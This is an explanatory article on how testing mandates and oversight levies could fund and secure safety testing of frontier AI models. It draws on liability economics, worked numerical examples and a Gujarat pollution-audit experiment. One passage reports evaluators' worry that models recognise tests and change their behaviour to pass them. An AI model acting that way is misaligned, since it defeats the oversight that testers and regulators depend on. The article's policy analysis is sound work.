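# Testing Mandates and Oversight Levies: Two Ways to Secure Safety Testing of Frontier AI

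## What a testing mandate and an oversight levy are

A testing mandate legally requires the developer of an AI model to test it, hire someone to test or audit it, or submit it to a public body. An oversight levy is a compulsory charge on developers that is used to fund their oversight, e.g. by paying for public testers and inspectors. Governments have long used both instruments in other industries, often together. In AI, most safety testing still depends on promises. In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House document agreeing to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that the steps in the document are voluntary.

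### Frontier models and how evaluators test them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws usually define frontier models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations (a hundred trillion trillion), counting those from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

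Compute is only a proxy for what a model can do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) prefers to define frontier AI by capability, as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. It grants that proxies are easier to administer and more predictable for companies. But a rule that counts only the compute used in the first stage of training misses what a model gains from later reinforcement learning or from extra compute when it is used. The definition also determines which companies are subject to a testing mandate or must pay an oversight levy.

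An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Evaluators typically give the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. Some test whether it could help someone hack a company or build a biological weapon, while others look for bad behaviour, such as lying or doing things nobody asked it to do. If the model proves very capable in a dangerous field, the developer can add safeguards, such as making it refuse certain requests, then test it again and decide whether to release it.

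SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology capabilities, tested OpenAI's Astra model before its release in 2026. According to SecureBio's own disclosure, cited by NPR, it agreed with OpenAI on five business days, narrowed its work to fit, but got four. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

More time would not remove every doubt. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of control over AI systems, told NPR that it is hard to know whether results mean much outside the specific settings of the test. Evaluators also worry that models increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour to pass them. The worst conduct that testers provoke is only a lower bound on the worst the system could do, as Brundage and colleagues point out. Neither a mandate nor a levy can therefore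 provide certainty, but they can provide more testing, by better-placed people with more time.

### Evaluations and compliance audits

A compliance audit checks whether a developer followed the law or its own published safety framework, which describes the dangers the developer will watch for and how it will respond to them. The auditor can often do this from records and interviews, without running the model.

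If a developer promises in its framework to test every new model for biological risk before release, a compliance auditor checks that the test took place, that the right executive saw the result, and that the company published what it said it would. An evaluator judges whether, for example, four days of testing were enough and whether the questions were good. A developer with an undemanding framework could therefore pass a compliance audit every year.

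Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the law requires developers to publish governance frameworks and transparency reports, which gives auditors documents to audit against. But vague claims are hard to audit, and Brundage and colleagues find that claims about the effectiveness of safeguards are often vague. They also find that company frameworks often set the level of unacceptable risk very high.

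Audits can cover things that model tests cannot, including the security of the model's files, the use of unreleased models inside the company, and how managers decide that a model is safe enough. Brundage and colleagues want "frontier AI auditing" to combine all of this with evaluation of the systems themselves, based on deep access to non-public information. The word "audit" can therefore mean anything from a review of paperwork to something close to a full inspection, so a law that requires an audit might not require anyone to test a model.

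### Five choices inside "mandatory testing"

Arguments about mandatory testing often conflate five questions: who must act, who does the testing, who chooses the tester, who pays, and who can act on the result. For frontier AI in 2026, the answer to most of them is the developer. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that frontier companies largely control what gets assessed, who conducts the tests, who pays, what the public sees, and how the results are interpreted.

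OpenAI's newest arrangement illustrates this. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that their staff will work with internal systems and, depending on the assessment, may see unfinished versions of models, source code and training data. OpenAI also sets the limits. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation. It also reported one outside researcher's complaint that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations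 exist yet, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees.

Money explains at most some of these limits. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, accepts no payment from AI companies but still needs OpenAI's consent to get access. A levy that changed only who pays evaluators would leave the terms of access unchanged.

Other fields show that one of the five answers need not determine the others. For example, a company can pay for a review without choosing the reviewer. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can require a review of a financial firm by an independent "skilled person". Kalkar and colleagues note that either the regulator or the firm may appoint the reviewer, but the firm pays in both cases.

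The last question, who can act on the result, gets the least attention but may matter most. If only the developer receives the report, the developer alone decides whether to delay a release. If the report is published, customers, investors and journalists can respond. A regulator with power over the release can stop it, provided the law also requires that the regulator receive the findings.

### Forms of duty and sources of money

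A mandate can take three forms. The law can require a developer to test its own model, which gives the work to the people who know the system best but also have the most to gain from a good result. It can require the developer to hire an outside reviewer, as Illinois will from 2028 with annual audits. Or it can require the developer to submit the model to a public body, which can draw on the government's security expertise but is subject to salary caps, funding restrictions and changes of political direction.

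Private reviewers may need a government licence or designation to assess AI developers or systems. Those that have one are usually called independent verification organizations (IVOs). California adopted a framework for designating IVOs, SB 813, in September 2026, but Kalkar and colleagues point out that it does not require any developer to use one.

The money can come from four places:

- the developer's direct payment to the reviewer. Where the developer also chooses the reviewer, the arrangement is called auditee-pays;
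- a user fee, which is a levy tied to a particular service or application, such as the review of a new drug;
- an industry-wide levy, which a company owes because it belongs to the industry, whether or not anyone reviews its products that year;
- general taxation.

A levy differs from a voluntary pool in being compulsory. Meta, for example, voluntarily pays for its Oversight Board, an outside body that hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts. The money goes through an irrevocable trust, which began with $130 million over six years. The trust holds the contracts with board members, so Meta does not employ them directly. But the board still depends on Meta to top up the trust, and Kalkar and colleagues consider this reliance on goodwill the model's weakness. An organization can also combine public and industry funding. The Health Effects Institute, which studies the harm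 caused by air pollution, takes money from both the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry, and keeps its review committees separate from both sponsors.

Duties and funding sources combine freely, as the following table shows.

| Combination | Duty on the company | Main source of money | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mandate, no levy | None; the company invites testers | Company payments, donations, taxes | Most outside testing of frontier models in 2026 |
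| Mandate without levy | Hire a reviewer | The company's direct payment | Annual audits in Illinois, from 2028 |
| Levy without mandate | None; the company may turn testers away | Industry-wide levy | Hypothetical: an industry-funded public laboratory with no right of access |
| Mandate with levy | Test the product and submit the results | The company's own budget for the trials, user fees towards the official review | New drugs in the United States |

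A testing mandate creates a duty to test, and an oversight levy funds the capacity to do it. Either can exist without the other, but each is weaker alone. Capacity is currently short. Brundage and colleagues estimate that probably only a few hundred full-time staff specialise in frontier safety evaluation, and they judge that outside organisations could not immediately meet demand if every developer asked for the most rigorous audits. A mandate passed under these conditions could lead to queues or to hurried work by inexperienced evaluators. The hypothetical laboratory in the table has the opposite problem, with plenty of staff but nothing to test when a developer refuses.

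### Who pays in late 2026

Developers pay for the tests they run in-house, and they also pay some outside evaluators. Anthropic will fund embedded evaluators from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic described this as a response to urgency and said that in the long term the money "should come from pooled or government sources", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Accenture has another commercial tie to Anthropic because it promotes Anthropic's tools to businesses. NPR found that neither company's press release mentioned the possible conflict of interest.

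Philanthropic funding has grown quickly. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. CNBC reports that METR received $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. Epoch AI, a research nonprofit that builds benchmarks and tracks the industry, lists a single October 2026 grant of $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving on its *Funders* page. This money frees evaluators from relying on the companies they assess, but it comes from a fairly small number of donors who could change their minds.

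Taxpayers fund the public institutes. The best known, Britain's AI Security Institute, receives £66 million a year. Public money also reaches private evaluators. METR lists the British institute among its supporters and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. It also uses large amounts of free model access from AI companies. As NPR notes, METR has disclosed that this access and its work with unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies.

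Levies play little part in how testing is currently funded. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described a mix of philanthropy and company payments. They listed an industry-wide levy among the possible alternatives, along with payment by insurers, regulator-run pools and business customers, but did not recommend any of them because there is limited evidence on how such models perform.

### Four standards for comparing the instruments

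One standard is coverage, which means that an arrangement should reach every frontier developer, including the reluctant ones. Voluntary testing does badly on this standard. Brundage and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic had lasting relationships with outside evaluators, that practice varied more at Meta, Mistral and xAI, and that there was no known case of outside testing of a Chinese model before release. When only some companies take part, the careful ones also bear costs that their rivals avoid, which is one side of the free-rider problem.

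Tests must also be good, which takes time, skill and access, and the people who run them must be independent. Independence depends partly on who pays the assessors, but *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) also points to assessors who hold shares in an AI company or later take a job at a firm they assessed. A levy can remove the direct payment from company to assessor, but shareholdings, job offers and evaluators' fear of losing access to the next model need separate rules.

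A company may invest in safeguards earlier if it expects a serious outside review, but it has reason to do the minimum if it thinks the review will be a formality. Penalties and the power to hold back a release also affect the incentive to comply. A flat levy gives a company little reason to behave better, because the company owes the same sum whatever its test results.

The remaining standard is fairness of cost. Kalkar and colleagues argue that the companies should pay, since they create the risks, profit from the products and know more about the dangers than anyone else. But a developer may be able to pass a levy on to its customers through higher prices. Economists call the question of who finally bears the cost "incidence". A charge that a giant company would hardly notice could also keep a small one out of the market. Brundage and colleagues make the same point about audits, which might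 lead start-ups to give up on launching a product. A sliding scale of fees would ease that burden, but the largest developers would then be asked to pay for the scrutiny of their smaller competitors.

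## Why developers test too little and nobody volunteers to pay for oversight

Frontier developers test their models, and some also pay outsiders to test them, but economic theory gives two reasons to expect less testing than the public would want. First, most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people other than its developer, so the developer has less reason to look for danger. Second, good testing methods help every developer, including those that paid nothing for them, so each would rather free ride by letting its rivals pay. A testing mandate is a remedy for the first problem, and a levy is a remedy for the second.

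### A test that mostly benefits other people

Suppose a test costs $10 million and would lead to a fix that cuts the chance of a $2 billion harm from 3% to 2%. (The figures here and in the examples that follow are illustrative.) The expected benefit to society is 1% of $2 billion, or $20 million. That is more than the test costs, so it should go ahead.

Now suppose the developer would bear only a tenth of the harm, through lawsuits and lost business. The test is worth $2 million to the developer and costs it $10 million. A developer that cares only about profit doesn't run it, because it would lose $8 million. In general, such a developer tests only if

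share of the harm it bears × cut in probability × size of the harm ≥ cost of the test.

With these numbers, the developer would have to bear at least half of the harm before the test paid for itself.

Delay widens the gap. If testing holds back a release and $5 million of profit goes to a rival, the developer's shortfall grows to $13 million, even though society loses little when customers switch. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. It also notes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. An epidemic that someone started with a chatbot's help could be all three.

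### Why lawsuits do not close the gap

One remedy is to make the developer pay for all the harm it causes. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) shows that this is enough in the simplest case, where a company spends x on care, an accident has probability p(x), and the accident does harm h. The best level of care for society minimizes x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. Under strict liability, the company pays h whenever an accident happens, so it faces the same total and chooses that level of care without any official needing to know how risky the activity is.

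This fails if victims might not sue, or if the company can't pay. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, writes q for the chance of a suit and y for the company's assets. The company now minimises

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y),

because it pays the smaller of the harm and its assets, and only if someone sues. The developer's one-tenth share could arise in just this way. With $500 million in assets and a 40% chance of a successful suit, it expects to pay $200 million for a $2 billion harm. Courts could make up for the suits that never come by multiplying damages by 1/q, which is 2.5 here. But a company with $500 million can no more pay $5 billion than $2 billion. Lawyers call such a company "judgment proof", and Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, stresses that this happens to firms as well as individuals. Today's largest AI companies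 could pay a $2 billion judgment, but probably not the damages from a pandemic.

A safety regulation binds a company regardless of its assets and whether or not anyone would sue. Its weakness, in Shavell's model, is that the regulator knows how risks vary across companies but not which company poses which risk, so it sets one standard to suit the average. If the law required the $10 million test for a model that could do only $500 million of harm, the developer would spend $10 million to reduce expected harm by $5 million. A model that could do $20 billion of harm might warrant much more testing than the law required, but regulation alone gives its developer no reason to do more.

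Shavell concludes that governments should generally use both regulation and liability. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it would without liability, since the threat of lawsuits leads the riskier companies to exceed it. If suits are too unlikely or companies' assets too small, liability adds nothing, and the regulator must set the standard as high as it would without it.

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, names four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation. Two favour regulation of frontier AI, because developers might be unable to pay for the harm they cause and might escape suit. But developers usually know more than officials about their models, which favours liability. Administrative cost also favours liability, at least in part, because, although litigation is expensive, nobody has to pay for it until harm occurs.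 Kalkar and colleagues cite Shavell in support of making companies fund verification, on the ground that companies know more about the risks. In Shavell's model, that knowledge favours liability over regulation, and it doesn't settle who should fund a tester.

Schwartzstein and Shleifer raise one of the two main objections to combining regulation and liability as Shavell suggests. They argue that if innovation benefits society more than it benefits the innovator, fear of lawsuits can discourage too much useful activity. On this view, complying with a safety standard should reduce a company's liability, and sometimes remove it entirely.

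The other objection seems more serious for AI, because it concerns what developers believe. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, assume that developers are more optimistic than the rest of society about the harm their systems will do. Suppose a developer thinks the $10 million test would cut the risk by only 0.2 percentage points. Even if it expected to pay for all the harm, it would value the test at $4 million and still wouldn't run it. (In an extension of Shavell's model, companies similarly underestimate a risk that the regulator knows.) Guerreiro and colleagues show that taxes on expected or actual harm also fail when the regulator can't observe what developers believe.

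They propose approval in two stages. The regulator first decides whether to allow immediate release or require a trial with a limited number of users, and then uses the trial results to decide whether to allow a wider release or withdraw the system. This approach relies on the regulator's judgment of the risk rather than the developer's beliefs. An earlier version of the paper, by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) under the same title, found that mandatory testing alone was insufficient, but that combining it with liability came close to the best outcome when tests were cheap.

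### Whether customers and insurers already reward testing

Critics of regulation can reply that the market already punishes carelessness, and this argument has some merit. Shavell accepts that if customers knew a product's risks perfectly, they would pay less for a risky one, and the seller would have the right incentives even without liability.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that sells access to a language model to several competing companies. The paper's example is travel agencies whose chatbots might give unqualified legal advice about cancelled bookings. Such mistakes hurt the agencies, so they will pay more for a safer model, and the developer profits from safety even if its own reputation is not at stake. Competition generally leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit.

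The developer may still invest too little, because it has to bargain with the agencies and doesn't receive the full value of its work. For example, if safety training costs $10 million and is worth $16 million to the agencies, but the developer can bargain for only half of that value, it would get $8 million and so doesn't do the training. Tsoy also models only smaller, everyday errors, not catastrophic risks. A travel agency has reason to complain about its chatbot's advice, but most victims of a biological attack would not be the developer's customers.

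Shavell shows that if insurers can observe how much care a company takes, premiums will reflect it. If they can't, they typically sell only partial cover, and companies take less care than they should. But even a perfectly informed insurer would not fix the weak incentive in the first example. The developer expects to pay $200 million if the harm occurs, so a one-point cut in the risk saves its insurer $2 million, and the insurer would lower the premium by at most that amount. Insurance passes on the incentive that liability creates but cannot add the missing $8 million. Guerreiro and colleagues point to recent efforts by major insurers to exclude AI-related liabilities from corporate policies, so some insurers may not pass on even that incentive.

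Reputation and caution do restrain developers somewhat. In April 2026, Anthropic released its Claude Mythos model to a restricted group, in what it called Project Glasswing. Guerreiro and colleagues cite this as an example of a developer choosing a limited trial without being legally required to. In their model, developers sometimes choose such trials, but do not fully count the harm to others when deciding. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that evidence of their long-term effectiveness is limited so far. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), whose co-authors included staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, considered self-regulation an important first step but unlikely to be enough.

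### How large a penalty a mandate needs

A legal duty to run the $10 million test changes the developer's decision only if ignoring the duty costs more than obeying it. The developer saves $8 million by not testing, so the condition is

chance of detection × fine ≥ $8 million.

If officials catch every missing test, a fine of $8 million is just enough to deter the developer. If they catch one in four, the fine must be $32 million. If they catch one in a hundred, it must be $800 million, which is more than the $500 million the developer owns. A legal cap below $8 million would make the mandate ineffective even with perfect detection.

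The reasoning comes from the economist Gary Becker, who argues in *Crime and Punishment* (1974) that a person commits an offence if its expected benefit exceeds what they could get by spending the same time and resources on something else. Catching offenders costs money, while a fine only moves money from one party to another. If offenders care only about the average outcome, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and fine those few enormous sums.

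Becker discusses why this could fail. Judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very severe. People with experience of the courts tend to think that certainty of punishment deters more than severity, and Becker cites studies of seven serious crimes in the United States that usually found the same. In his theory, people respond this way if they like risk. A start-up about to run out of money might respond similarly, because a fine it can't pay is no worse than the bankruptcy it already faces. So a mandate for AI testing needs inspectors as well as large fines.

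Letting an official block the release of an untested model reduces this dependence on fines, since the developer could lose its revenue from the model. But the official still needs to know whether the test was any good.

### Tests that satisfy the law and find little

Inspectors can easily check whether a developer filed a test report, but have much more trouble checking how thorough the test was. Suppose a shallow test costs $1 million and cuts the risk of the $2 billion harm by 0.05 percentage points. That reduction is worth $1 million to society and $100,000 to the developer. The developer loses $0.9 million on the shallow test and $8 million on the thorough one, so it prefers the shallow test by $7.1 million. If inspectors recognise only one shallow test in twenty, the fine must be $142 million to deter the developer from choosing the shallow test.

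Officials can require things that are easier to check, such as a minimum number of days or access to particular versions of the model. The 20 working days that AEF-1 suggests for many evaluations would rule out the most hurried work, but a tester could spend them on easy questions. Shavell describes the same difficulty in negligence law, where courts judge companies by the care they can observe and companies neglect whatever is hard to write into the standard.

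If the developer chooses and pays an outside tester, the tester might have no more reason than the developer to look hard for problems. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities and could go to another agency if the first didn't give them the top rating. The agencies therefore had a reason to be generous, and securities backed by risky mortgages carried top ratings. A testing mandate could make this problem worse in AI by guaranteeing demand for testers while leaving developers free to choose lenient ones.

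### Tools that nobody wants to pay for

Some testing tools, such as a bank of difficult biology questions or a simulated network for testing whether a model can hack, are useful to every developer. Suppose there are five developers, and each dollar that anyone spends on these shared tools saves each developer $0.30. Each dollar then saves the five developers a total of $1.50.

If all five developers pay $8 million each, the fund has $40 million and each developer gets $12 million of benefit, for a net gain of $4 million. If one withholds its share, the fund has $32 million and each developer gets $9.6 million of benefit. The net gain is then $9.6 million for the developer that withheld and $1.6 million for each of the four that paid.

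| Developers paying $8 million | Net result for each payer | Net result for each non-payer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | gains $4 million | – |
| 4 | gains $1.6 million | gains $9.6 million |
| 3 | loses $0.8 million | gains $7.2 million |
| 0 | – | nothing |

Whatever the others do, a developer gets back only $0.30 of each dollar it contributes, so it does better by contributing nothing. If all five reason this way, there is no fund, and they miss out on a combined gain of $20 million.

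A voluntary agreement is possible. Four of the five developers might keep paying if each believed that its own departure would end the fund, because the remaining three would lose money by continuing. But the fifth would still get all the benefits for free, so each of the four would have a reason to hope that it could be the one that doesn't pay. The question of how to pay for outside scrutiny is not new. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) recommended a task force to study options for conducting and funding third-party audits.

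A levy solves this problem. If the law requires each developer to pay $8 million toward the shared tools, each of the five gains $4 million net. Requiring each developer to test its own model would leave the problem in place, because each can comply using private tools it builds for itself. Such a duty might make shared tools more valuable, perhaps raising each developer's return from $0.30 to $0.50 per dollar, but a developer would still lose money by paying for them voluntarily.

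The levy depends on somebody spending the money well. If each dollar spent on tools returned only $0.15 to each of the five developers, together they would get back $0.75, and the levy would make sense only if the public gained at least $0.25 from better testing.

### What the levy leaves unchanged

The developer in the first example owes its $8 million levy whether or not it runs the test. Running the test would still cost the developer $10 million and bring it $2 million, so doubling the levy would not give it any more reason to test.

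A charge that depended on risk would give a developer a reason to test if a thorough test and the resulting fix cut its bill by more than $8 million. *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (Shavell 2011) finds that a tax tied to expected harm can make up for the lawsuits that victims never bring, although it favors relying on liability first. But officials would need good tests to estimate a model's expected harm before they could set the tax.

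A levy could also pay public testers to run the $10 million test. Society would then get its $20 million benefit even though the developer had no reason to test, as long as someone was required to act on the result. But only a mandate to submit the model would guarantee the testers access before release.

### Who finally bears the cost

Kalkar and colleagues write that in drug regulation, the costs of verification fall on the companies that want to sell drugs and not on the users. The companies do pay the bill, but who ultimately bears the cost depends on whether they then raise prices, cut spending or leave the market.

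Suppose a government wants $40 million a year from five developers with combined revenue of $100 billion and 20 new models between them. The amounts that a very large company and an entrant would owe depend heavily on the form of the charge:

| Form of charge | Developer with $40 billion in revenue and eight new models | Entrant with $40 million in revenue and one new model |
|---|---|---|
| Flat, $8 million per company | $8 million (0.02% of revenue) | $8 million (20%) |
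| 0.04% of revenue | $16 million (0.04%) | $16,000 (0.04%) |
| $2 million per new model | $16 million (0.04%) | $2 million (5%) |

A flat charge doesn't vary with sales, so the price that was most profitable before the levy is still the most profitable afterwards. The company's owners bear the cost, at least at first. Tsoy makes the same distinction about the fees companies pay for access to a model. Charges per unit of text reduce how much the companies produce, while a fixed subscription doesn't. But a flat levy that amounted to 20% of revenue could keep an entrant out of the market, and with fewer competitors, customers might pay higher prices anyway.

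A revenue charge burdens entrants much less. It makes each sale slightly less profitable, so a developer may pass part of it on to customers, especially if they have no good alternative. At 0.04%, the effect on prices would be tiny. A per-model charge matches the work each new model creates for testers, but it encourages developers to release fewer models or to describe a new model as an update to an old one.

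A testing mandate also burdens some developers more than others. A compulsory $10 million test works like a per-model charge, and it would take a quarter of the entrant's annual revenue. Tsoy finds that strict minimum safety levels increase safety investment but reduce profits, and could drive a developer out of the market. If public testers ran the same test and charged developers according to revenue, the entrant could pay much less, and the giants would pay most of the cost.

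### Why a regulator might serve the industry

The government in these examples has tried to serve the public, but the theory of regulatory capture predicts that it often won't. George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the best-known statement of the theory, argued that industries generally obtain the regulation they want and that it operates mainly for their benefit.

The usual explanation is that a few companies have a lot to gain while the public's losses are spread across many people. In the first example, a weak mandate that let all five developers skip the $10 million test would save each of them $8 million. It would also impose $90 million of expected harm on everyone else ($18 million from each developer), or about 26 cents for each of 340 million Americans. The five companies would hire lobbyists, while hardly anyone would write to Congress about so small a loss.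 In AI, the problem is made worse because the people best able to judge a test have often worked for a developer or may want to.

Regulatory capture can affect both mandates and levies. Developers might lobby for a mandate that accepts shallow tests, or large developers might support an expensive one because it keeps entrants out. Under a levy, testers don't need to win contracts from the companies they test, but if one developer pays 40% of a regulator's budget, the regulator may worry about driving it abroad. A fixed budget that no company can reduce would ease that worry.

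The main objection to capture theory is that it can explain almost any result. If a regulator is lenient, supporters can say the industry has captured it, and if it is strict, they can say it is protecting large companies from small ones. The theory is more useful as a list of things to check, such as who appoints the regulator, who sets its budget and where its staff work next. The theory also doesn't show that no regulation would be better, since a developer that tests itself without oversight has no regulator to capture.

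### Free riding between countries

Governments can free ride as well. Suppose a quarter of the possible victims of the $2 billion harm live in the developer's home country. The test is worth $5 million to that country and $20 million to the world. A government that counts only harm to its own people would not require a domestic company to spend $10 million on the test. It might also fear that the delay from testing would help a foreign rival. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that governments increasingly see AI development as economically and strategically important, which strengthens that fear.

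Shared testing methods raise the same problem. If one country's levy pays for good evaluation methods and its testers publish them, developers and governments elsewhere can use them without paying. Keeping the methods secret would limit this free riding, but it would also waste much of their value.

Countries with large markets can make testing a condition of sale and base a levy on domestic sales, so that a developer can't avoid the testing or the levy by moving its headquarters. But neither measure would reach a foreign developer that kept a dangerous model for its own use or served only other markets.

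## Pollution audits in Gujarat: an experiment on who pays the auditor

If a company chooses and pays its own reviewer, the reviewer has a reason to be lenient. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that tested this prediction in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The researchers changed who chose, paid and checked the pollution auditors at about half of 473 plants, then measured how honest the auditors were and how much the plants polluted.

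### A mandate that produced little information

Gujarat already had a testing mandate without a levy. Since 1996, under a High Court scheme, plants with high pollution potential have had to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits the plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. A plant that files no report risks closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

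The scheme had safeguards. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. But plants could still shop around for a favourable report, and the prices suggest that many did. Plants under the old system reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. At 24,000 rupees, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported. The board thought the reports so unreliable that it reviewed most of them only as a formality. Industry asked the High Court to scrap the audits because the board wasn't following up on them, but the court refused.

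### How the trial worked

The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions to a reformed system and left 240 under the old one. The reform covered the audit years 2009 and 2010 and had four parts:

- The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool instead of a fee from the plant.
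- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

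The researchers raised the money for the pool themselves, so the trial tested paying auditors centrally, but not how plants would respond to a levy that charged them for it.

### How the researchers detected false reports

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of plants under the old system. The auditors there didn't know that anyone might check their work. The researchers could then compare an auditor's reading with an independent reading of the same pollutant at the same plant.

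The clearest example is particulate matter from boiler chimneys, for which the legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit and that 73% were between 75% and 100% of it. The colleges found 19% of plants in that band and 59% over the limit. Auditors seem to have invented readings that met the limit without being suspiciously low. Under the reform, auditors placed 39% of plants in the band, while the colleges found 14% there, so false reporting fell but didn't stop.

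A gap between two readings could appear even if the auditor was honest, because plants knew the audit dates in advance and could have switched on their pollution controls for the day. But plants in both groups could do this, so it doesn't easily explain why the gap shrank under the reform. If anything, Duflo and colleagues expected plants facing honest auditors to do it more, which would make the reform look less effective than it was.

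### What changed

The table gives the main results. The standard deviation measures how widely pollution readings vary, and it lets the researchers average pollutants with different units. The confidence intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Outcome | Level under the old system | Effect of the reform | Approximate 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess of auditors' "within the limit" readings over the colleges' | 28.8 points | −23.4 points | −31.0 to −15.8 |
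| Auditors' average reading minus the colleges' | −0.30 standard deviations | +0.21 | +0.07 to +0.35 |
| Plants' pollution, all pollutants | 0.08 standard deviations | −0.21 | −0.41 to −0.02 |
| Water pollution only | 0.11 standard deviations | −0.30 | −0.61 to +0.01 |
| Air pollution only | 0.02 standard deviations | −0.05 | −0.16 to +0.06 |
| Share of plants' readings within the limit | 57.3% | +2.7 points | −2.6 to +8.0 |

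False reports of compliance fell by 23.4 percentage points, or about 80%. This estimate covers only plants that filed audits, and each year between 26% and 36% of the plants in each group did not. Adjusting for the kinds of plants that failed to file lowers the estimate to 19 points. The reform made no clear difference to how many plants filed.

The evidence that plants cut their pollution is weaker. The researchers surveyed plants in both groups about six months after the last audits and found an average fall of 0.21 standard deviations. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of organic pollution in water, that is about 43 milligrams per litre at plants whose wastewater got no further treatment elsewhere. The legal limit was 30, and the average reading was 191. But part of the estimate comes from a few very dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the top 1%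 of readings, the effect shrank to 0.11 standard deviations and was marginally significant. They think the extreme readings were genuine, because the same plants had records of violations.

Few plants moved from breaking the limit to meeting it. The cuts seem to have come mainly from the worst polluters, probably because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. When inspectors found a plant at less than 1.5 times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off its power in fewer than 10% of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%.

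The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought $7,300 in benefits from lower pollution. They warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions and count only part of what plants spent on cleaning up.

### Which part of the reform worked

The sample was too small to test each part of the reform separately, so the trial can't show how much central payment contributed, which is the part a levy would fund. The reform also raised the average fee from 24,000 to 45,000 rupees, so the effect of changing who paid can't be separated from the effect of paying more.

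In the trial's second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Over the two years, the same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the reform than at plants under the old system. So the reform can't have worked only by attracting more honest firms, or by making firms richer and therefore more careful everywhere.

Auditors under the reform reported higher pollution from the start of the first year, before anyone offered them a bonus for accuracy, so the other three parts had some effect without it. When the bonus began, reported pollution at these plants rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others (95% confidence interval roughly 0.08 to 0.44). This suggests that the bonus helped too, but the researchers introduced it everywhere at once, so something else that changed at the same time could have caused the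 rise. Tentative evidence suggests that checks also mattered by themselves, because under the old system audit firms reported more accurately after a surprise visit to one of their plants.

For the rest, Duflo and colleagues rely on economic reasoning. If a central pool paid the auditors but plants still chose them, lenient auditors would get more work. If auditors earned more but nobody checked them, they could keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the plant. Checks alone would be weak because plants would still hire auditors known for leniency. A randomly assigned auditor paid less than the measurements cost would have a reason to skip them. If this reasoning is right, a levy that only changed who paid the auditor would have achieved much less than the whole package did.

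### Why more inspections achieved little

The board also sends its own staff to inspect plants, and the same four economists tested whether more of these inspections would help. They ran this trial alongside the first but published it later, in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018). J-PAL, a research centre that runs randomized trials of public policies, describes the design in a summary with the same title. Of 960 highly polluting plants, 481 received extra inspections. Each of these plants was due one inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a two-in-three chance of another in each later quarter, or about three a year. The researchers assigned the extra inspections at random, so board staff couldn't send them where they expected the most pollution.

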